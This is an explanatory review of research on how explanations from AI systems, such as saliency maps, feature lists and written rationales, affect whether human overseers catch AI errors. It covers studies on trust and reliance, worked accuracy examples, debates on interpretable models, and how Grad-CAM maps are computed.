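# How convincing but unfaithful explanations can mislead human overseers of AI systems

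## What explanations are and how their effect on an overseer is measured

Many AI systems produce an output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or an answer to a question, that a human overseer must then accept, correct or reject. Legislation often requires such oversight, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes, but overseers may rely so heavily on a system's outputs that they miss its errors and unfair decisions. One proposed remedy is explanations, which come from explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that an explanation will help the overseer know when to trust a suggestion and when to doubt it, for instance because the explanation makes no sense.

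In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students, each image with a single finding from an AI system. For one image, the system wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the small air sacs of the lung. Some readers saw this suggestion without an explanation, while others also saw a coloured map over the image, a short written justification, or both. Each reader then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Expert radiologists had rated this image's explanations highly for factual content, and the explanations misled readers into agreeing with the wrong suggestion.

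### Kinds of explanation

The coloured map is a saliency map, a heat map over an image that marks the regions said to have most influenced the model's output. Software computes it from signals inside the model. It shows which regions were influential, but not what about them mattered. Highlighted words are a close equivalent for text. In one of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, and coloured highlights marked the words that had most influenced the AI's judgement.

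Feature lists suit systems that work on tables of data. A lender's system might reject a loan application and show the loan officer the factors that counted most, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, with a number or bar showing the weight of each.

Written rationales give reasons in ordinary sentences. The model in the X-ray study learned to write them from real radiology reports, so it described the place, size and certainty of a finding as a radiologist would. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce several kinds of rationale. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. A post hoc explanation is produced after the output, either by a separate method or through a further request to the model. Most saliency maps and feature lists are also post hoc. Readers cannot always tell which kind of explanation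 they are reading. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of reasoning traces instead of the traces. In their experiment, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, a second model summarised its traces, and a third model, which had played no part in producing the answers, wrote the post hoc justifications.

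### Faithful, plausible and factually correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of an explanation that are often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausible if it convinces the person who sees it. The distinction still holds for current systems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes explanations that are fluent, coherent and persuasive but fail to capture the computations that influenced the output.

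Kayser and colleagues add factual correctness, which concerns the patient rather than the model. An explanation is factually correct if its statements about the case are true. Three radiologists rated every explanation for factual correctness on a seven-point scale.

An invented example shows how an explanation can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" because of a small marker in the corner, which the hospital's portable scanner prints on every image. Patients too ill to leave their beds get portable scans, so the marker and pneumonia often appeared together in the model's training images. Suppose also that this patient has a cloudy patch in the right lung but not the left.

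| Explanation the doctor sees | Faithful | Plausible | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cloudy patch in the right lung" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Cloudy patch in the left lung" | No | Yes, until the doctor looks | No |
| "Portable scanner's marker in the corner" | Yes | No | Yes |

A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the patient. If a different model mistook the shadow of a rib for a cloudy patch in the left lung, the explanation "cloudy patch in the left lung" would be accurate about what caused the model's output but wrong about the X-ray.

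The explanation in the top row is a problem for an overseer. The doctor can check the statement against the image and will find it true, but this check doesn't reveal that the model would attach the same label to a healthy patient who happened to have a portable scan. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the legal decision then rests on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

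Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation of a complicated process leaves something out. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need it. So when participants in an experiment rate an explanation as good, they are rating its plausibility.

Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever its output is wrong. Users would soon accept the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection to how the system reached its outputs. Whether an explanation helps an overseer is therefore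 separate from whether it is faithful, and measuring whether it helps takes an experiment with people.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Such experiments measure different things under similar names. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) argues for distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour: the person follows the system's advice. The paper gives the example of two studies that both reported on "trust" but reached seemingly contradictory results because they measured different things. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and found that heat maps raised the figure. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and found that explanations had no effect.

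Attitudes and behaviour often diverge. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others and then relied on all of them equally. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, found mismatches between questionnaire answers and behaviour in several studies. Opinions about a system can also change without any change in the system itself. On average, Kayser and colleagues' participants believed the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written rationales, although the two were equally accurate by design.

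Decision accuracy is a separate measure, the share of final decisions that are right. A person who always follows an AI's advice is only as accurate as the AI. Researchers therefore speak of appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as following the AI's advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Two common sources of overreliance are automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and verification cost, the effort an overseer needs to check whether an output is right.

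Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Decision accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of them, and only 8 explicitly reported underreliance. They object that accuracy alone does not show how people reached their correct answers. A small calculation shows how much this can matter.

### What overall accuracy can hide

Suppose an AI system is correct in 70 of 100 cases. Without explanations, its overseer accepts 80% of the correct outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 70%.

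| Out of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 56 | 63 |
| Right outputs rejected (underreliance) | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance) | 15 | 21 |
| Correct judgments in total | 71 | 72 |

The overseer now lets 21 of the 30 errors through, up from 15, but a study that reported only the bottom row would record a slight improvement. The total rose because the overseer became more willing to accept outputs in general, and most outputs were right. An overseer who accepted everything without looking would score 70.

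If the AI is right in only 50 of the 100 cases and the overseer's habits stay the same, the overseer without explanations accepts 40 right outputs and rejects 25 wrong ones, for a total of 65 correct judgments. With explanations, the overseer accepts 45 right outputs and rejects 15 wrong ones, for a total of 60. The change in behaviour that produced a small gain in the earlier example now leads to five fewer correct judgments.

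The general rule is short. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs accepted and *w* the share of wrong outputs accepted, then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

In the example, explanations raise *a* by 0.10 and *w* by 0.20, so accuracy improves only if 0.10 × *p* is larger than 0.20 × (1 − *p*), that is, if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. A reader can use the two acceptance rates, but not the accuracy figure, to work out what would happen with a weaker system or on harder cases, as long as the overseer's habits carry over. The accuracy figure also treats every mistake alike. If letting an error through does twice as much harm as rejecting a right output, the explanations in the example raise the total harm from 44 units to 49 even when the AI is right 70% of the time.

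So overall accuracy can hide a loss of error detection, and error detection is usually the reason for having an overseer at all.

A real experiment shows a milder version of the pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Everyone received advice from a language model, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written explanations, which raised the share of correct decisions by a statistically significant three percentage points or so. People who saw explanations accepted right advice more often (74.6% versus 69.9%) and rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% versus 40.0%), though the second difference could easily be chance. The gain came from people agreeing with the advice more, with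 no sign that they had become better at spotting errors.

This does not prove that explanations made error detection worse. Only 4 of each participant's 16 listings came with wrong advice, so the experiment had far less data on error detection, which matters most to an overseer, than on how participants handled correct advice. The result is compatible with either a sizeable fall or a modest rise in the odds of catching an error. Most studies with a fairly accurate AI will have the same weakness.

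Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two extra verdicts beside the overall advice, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. These participants rejected wrong advice measurably less often (35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% without the extra verdicts) but accepted right advice more often (74.7%, compared with 69.8%). Their overall accuracy was about two points higher, which was not a significant difference. Under the formula, these rates imply that the extra verdicts would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 55% of the time.

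### Telling right from wrong, or saying yes more often

An overseer's two acceptance rates can change because the overseer gets better or worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or because the overseer demands less evidence before accepting anything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, has a separate measure for each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task in which the overseer looks for cues that something has gone wrong.

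The theory starts from a hit rate *H* and a false alarm rate *F*. For an overseer, *H* can be the share of right outputs accepted and *F* the share of wrong outputs accepted. A function *Z* converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and

criterion *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Higher sensitivity means better discrimination, and a lower criterion means that the person needs less evidence to say yes. In the invented example, the explanations mainly lower the overseer's criterion, from −0.42 to −0.90, while sensitivity falls only from 0.84 to 0.76.

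Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, and others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with further material. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, it was 0.19 lower for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People who knew the subject well were better at the task, but their criterion was just as low.

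People saw the explanations together with cues about the AI's uncertainty, so those cues may have caused part of the effect. The experiment also counted a "hit" when someone correctly reported a theme, rather than when they accepted a correct output from the AI. The lowered bar therefore means that people wanted less evidence before reporting a theme, and it reflects only indirectly how ready they were to agree with the AI.

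### The comparison that isolates the explanation

Because a recommendation can change people's decisions by itself, an experiment on explanations needs a group that sees the recommendation without an explanation. Comparing people who see an explained recommendation with people who have no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier studies in which explained AI had raised human accuracy and found that in each of them the AI alone would have done better. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them recognize the AI's mistakes.

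Palod and colleagues' experiment shows why it helps to include a group that sees only the AI's answer. Participants judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Those who also saw the model's reasoning trace accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, nearly the same as the 54.2% accepted by those who saw only the answer. Without the answer-only group, the 54.0% could be mistaken for an effect of the trace. The group that saw the trace did accept more of the right answers, 75.0% compared with 60.4%. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, they don't rule it out either.

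Even with a proper comparison group, acceptance is an imperfect sign of influence, because a doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong finding may have been about to make the same mistake unaided. Most researchers deal with this by asking for the person's own answer first, as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. They then focus on the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios for this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they had started out right and the AI was wrong. Where nobody recorded a first answer, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the same thing from a control group that worked without AI. However, asking first commits overseers to an answer before they see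 the AI's output, while many overseers at work see the output before they have formed a view.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally to the usual vocabulary. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and they count it as excessive only if it is higher than that of an ideally rational person with the same information. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of disagreements and nothing in the cases hints at which ones. The sensible policy is to follow it every time, although one in five of the outputs accepted this way will be wrong. Guo and colleagues would call this the right level of reliance, whereas the common definition treats it as overreliance. They therefore split an overseer's shortfall into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely overall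 and one from following it in the wrong cases. An accepted error is still harmful under their definition, but it is not by itself evidence that the overseer was careless.

Guo and colleagues' framework also implies that a perfectly rational overseer who already had the case and the AI's recommendation would gain nothing from an explanation, because it treats the explanation as a garbled version of information the overseer already holds. This assumes that the overseer knows how often the AI is right for every type of case. Real overseers don't know this, and a doctor who was unaware that the model was responding to a scanner's marker would learn it from a faithful explanation.

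## Three views of what explanations do for people who check AI

Researchers disagree about whether explanations help overseers, and about why so many experiments have found little benefit. Some think explanations help when they make the AI's output easier to check. Others think they mostly persuade people to accept more outputs, whether right or wrong. A third group blames the practice of building models that nobody can understand and explaining them afterwards, and argues that important decisions should use models whose workings people can inspect directly.

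### Explanations help when they make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, though people may not make it consciously. Many researchers have instead attributed it to biases that people can hardly avoid. The paper points out that people overrule automated suggestions all the time. Few would send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss. An overseer can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people check only when they expect the gain to be worth the effort.

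A simple version of the calculation runs as follows. Suppose the AI is right with probability *q*, a correct final answer is worth *B* to the overseer, and checking costs effort worth *c* but always exposes and corrects a mistake. Accepting the answer unchecked is worth *q* × *B* on average, and checking it is worth *B* − *c*. Checking therefore pays only if

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *c*.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking is worth only half a cent, so overseers have less reason to check a better system. In this model, an explanation helps by lowering *c*, the effort of checking.

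The model could account for the disappointing results of earlier experiments, in which checking the AI's explanation often took about as much work as doing the task. Someone answering a question about a passage saves little work by reading the AI's argument about that passage. Adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photographed meal is no easier than estimating the calories of the whole meal.

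Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five studies with 731 online participants in total. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits and had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line through the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

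The opening study varied the size of the maze. In small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, the highlighted route did not change how often they accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but did not clearly find one.

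They then varied how hard the explanation was to check. Written directions, which participants had to trace square by square, led to more overreliance than the highlighted line in both medium and large mazes. People with written directions did no better or worse than people with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that the mere presence of directions did not increase trust. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers.

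The remaining studies dealt with rewards. Overreliance fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, participants chose between a fixed payment for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller payment for solving it with an explanation as well. The smaller payment was adjusted based on their choices to find how much they would give up for the explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

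A maze makes an explanation unusually easy to check, because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong answer came with a route that exposed the mistake, and they acknowledge that real AI systems do not supply such ideal explanations. Their studies are good evidence that people will use an easy check when they have one, but they do not show how often explanations provide one outside a maze.

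Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think that explanations rarely improve people's decisions. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the useful cases to NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick.

The same kind of explanation can pass this test for one task and fail it for another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia. A reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlighted words will feel reassured about a wrong answer.

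Easy verification can make even a poor AI useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct suggestion, the person can accept those and sort the remaining images unaided. The expected accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, as they do here.

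Fok and Weld collected 29 published comparisons and classified each by whether its explanations allowed verification. Five clearly showed people and AI together outperforming either alone because of the explanations, and in all five people could verify the answer. The tasks included mazes, trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia articles. In three others, people and AI together also outperformed either alone, but they did so even when people saw only the AI's suggestion and its confidence. The match between verification and success is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were public.

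In many important tasks, people can do little to verify an AI's answer, whatever explanation comes with it. Nobody can confirm from a list of factors that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An explanation can still reveal a serious flaw, for example by highlighting a mark outside the lung as the reason for a lung cancer diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect this to help only occasionally. An AI often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible, and it may also reach the right answer for a bad reason. An overseer who spots a bad reason must still solve the case from scratch.

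Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. A person may guess an answer by intuition and then write a justification that had no part in the guess. Others can still use this unfaithful justification to check the answer. The full list of numerical weights in a large linear model, however, is faithful but almost useless for checking one case. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people find faults in a model, audit it or learn over time what it can do.

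### Explanations mostly persuade

Critics in medicine doubt that current explanations give clinicians anything they can check. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject the idea that explanations will make AI decisions transparent and give health-care workers good reason to trust them. According to MIT News's summary of a study that Ghassemi co-wrote, explanation methods can describe broadly how a system works but are unreliable or superficial for individual decisions. This limits their use for oversight, because overseers have to judge individual decisions.

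*Uncovering the black box 2*, a university course document, quotes Ghassemi and colleagues on the limits of a heat map on a chest X-ray. A clinician can't tell from the map whether the model responded to a cloudy area in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a pixel texture caused by the imaging equipment and unrelated to disease, because all three could lie within the same bright patch. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have considered important, so they may overlook its mistakes.

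*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes the same process for skin cancer. If an AI highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist will look there for a sign of melanoma. If the dermatologist finds one, they will assume the AI based its diagnosis on that sign, although it may have responded to a nearby surgical pen mark.

Ghassemi and colleagues would rather establish a model's reliability through thorough testing, including on data from outside the place where it was developed. The debate in medicine continues, and Cinà and colleagues (2025) collected and appraised seven separate arguments about explainable AI.

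Explanations may also persuade people who never examine them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a hypothesis that people form a rough idea of how competent an AI is, treat the presence of explanations as a general sign of competence, and then follow its advice without looking closely at the case. The paper also mentions an experiment in which explanations raised agreement with the AI even when their content was random. Longer explanations may persuade people in a similar way. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a finding that they made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It suggests that readers take long, fluent text as a sign of expertise.

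*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found from questionnaire answers that people who made more use of an AI's explanations tended to trust the AI more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. Both relationships were fairly weak, and they may have arisen because people who already trusted the AI were content to read its explanations. Some participants also treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a warning about the answer, which is how supporters of explanations hope people will use them.

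The idea that people respond to the form of a reason rather than its content is much older than explainable AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York and asked to go first. They gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one that added no information ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large otherwise.

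| Share of people who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which they agree to a request if it comes with any reason at all. When agreeing would be a greater burden, they pay attention to what the reason is.

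Popular accounts often leave out the bottom row, and the evidence in the top row is weaker than it looks. For a small favour, 14 people agreed when given an empty reason and 9 agreed when given none, a difference of only five people. A blog post from Columbia University, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pools both kinds of favour and finds agreement of 37.5% without a reason and 50% with an empty one. The difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. Folkes ran further copier experiments in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) and did not reproduce the original result. People were less willing to agree when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and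 sometimes not.

If the original pattern is real, it fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues as well as that of their critics. The empty reason made people more likely to agree when agreeing was a small inconvenience, but not when it was a large one. Similarly, participants in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the copier experiment's three conditions to software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain each recommendation was.

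Trust was higher with both kinds of explanation. On a five-point scale, the median response to the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. People given empty explanations were about as satisfied with their amount and content as people given real ones. The researchers had set the app to recommend a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Four of the ten people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

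With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues did not attempt statistical tests, and all their participants had a background in information technology. One of the empty explanations also promised people the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in the group that saw this explanation who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise and not to the word "since". The experiment did not test whether people catch errors, because choosing the salad was not clearly a mistake. Its most useful lesson is about method. Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having an explanation at all.

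At least one experiment found that plausible explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations, which the researchers call bogus, followed the AI, and participants tended to stick to their own intuition. Such explanations may be least persuasive on subjects where people are happy to trust their own taste.

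### High-stakes decisions need models that people can read

Some critics object only to post hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues warn regulators against demanding explanations of black-box medical AI, because in practice these are post hoc. They say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They contrast such explanations with interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly.

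Rudin (2018) argues for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Explaining such a model usually means building a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin argues that this second model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original, and people could use it instead. If it matches the original in 90% of cases, then 10% of its explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which.

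Even a second model that matches nearly every output of the first may use different information to do so. For example, a system might predict whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A judge would then get the false explanation that the system rated a defendant high-risk for being black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica built its own model of the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

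Rudin illustrates how little a saliency map reveals with a photograph of a dog and two heat maps, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". The maps look almost the same. Someone who sees only the map for the correct label may gain confidence in the model that the map does not justify.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a set of rules short enough to memorise. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A machine-learning algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

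A judge can see at once that the short rules leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and can consider it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The short rules also need fewer data entries, so mistakes are less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

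The scanner's marker example in the previous section has a real counterpart in medicine. Rudin describes a neural network that Zech and colleagues found to be responding to the word "portable" on X-ray images. An interpretable model would have made the problem obvious, but Rudin concedes that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed it. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations are better suited to finding faults in a model than to checking its individual outputs.

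Rudin argues that simple, interpretable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. For such data, she calls the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by no more than 1%. The team gained much more from understanding the models, which helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions. Rudin therefore proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions that nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

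Rudin admits that interpretable models take more time and expertise to build, and that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. The proposal also offers little help with language models, since no short list of rules can do what a chatbot does. Interpretable models may not be enough even where they can be built. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people made no better decisions with interpretable models than with post hoc explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that researchers have taken faithfulness for granted in models with built-in interpretability, as they have with post hoc explanations.

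### The questions that divide them

Much of the dispute depends on whether explanations are faithful in practice. If most post hoc explanations accurately described how a model works, Rudin's case against them would be much weaker. Fok and Weld's argument would hardly change, because even an accurate explanation may give the overseer no way to check the answer.

Something that only looks like an explanation might also persuade people. If people treat reasons as a sign of competence, a technical-looking picture or an empty sentence should make them more willing to agree with the AI, even when it adds no information. If people weigh effort against reward, as Vasconcelos and colleagues believe, an explanation that doesn't help them check the AI's answer should make little difference, as happened with the written directions in the mazes.

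Experiments with heat maps and feature lists, and trials with doctors, can show whether explanations help people catch more errors. The effect may differ between experts and lay users. Experts are better able to check an explanation because they know the subject. But that knowledge also makes it easier for them to think of a good reason why part of an image is highlighted, and to assume that the model used that reason.

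Written explanations might work differently from visual ones. A sentence can name the feature that a heat map only indicates, which gives the overseer a definite claim to check. But a fluent paragraph can also sound like a colleague's opinion, and checking every claim in it may take longer than checking the AI's answer.

The views also differ on whether faithful explanations would solve the problem. Rudin expects people to find more flaws when they can see what a model really does. Fok and Weld expect little improvement in individual decisions unless the answer also becomes easier to verify. The film review shows why they disagree. If the AI really did rely on the praise for the special effects, its explanation would be faithful, but a reader might still believe its wrong answer.

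## Do explanations show what the model actually did?

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, so researchers change the model or its input in a known way and check whether the explanation changes as it should. The results vary widely between methods, and even between studies of the same model.

### How software computes a saliency map

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel in an image and returns a score for each possible label. The simplest saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented, shows how much the score for one label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of the score *S* with respect to the image *x*:

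*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*.

The software computes the gradient for all pixels at once by working backwards through the model, from the score to the image. It then colours the pixels with the largest values most brightly, often ignoring whether a value is positive or negative.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness 0.9 and 0.1, and the model's score is 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂. The gradient is (2, −3), so a gradient map highlights the second pixel, where a small change would move the score most. But the second pixel is almost black and took only 0.3 off the score, while the first added 1.8. Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, which gives (1.8, −0.3) and highlights the first pixel. Both maps are accurate, but the gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, while gradient times input shows how much each pixel contributed.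 An overseer who sees only a coloured picture cannot tell which of the two it shows.

In real models, a pixel that matters can have a gradient near zero because the score has already levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the model, which produces sharp, detailed pictures.

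Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, highlights regions instead of single pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters that respond to visual patterns. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps as follows:

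1. Choose a label *c* and compute the gradient of its score *y* with respect to every cell of every feature map *A*ₖ.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ, where the sum runs over the map's *Z* cells.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and replace negative numbers with zero: *L* = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ).
4. Stretch the resulting grid over the original image.

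In an invented case, two feature maps have four cells each. The gradients for the first map are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients for the second are −0.2, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, so its weight is −0.25.

| Cell | First feature map | Second feature map | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
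| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1.0 | 0 |

The finished map is bright at the top left and blank along the bottom, although the bottom right held considerable evidence against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. An overseer deciding whether to reject the label might still want to see them.

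Grad-CAM maps are also coarser than they look, because the smooth image is made by stretching a grid of values. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be about 2.5 centimetres wide.
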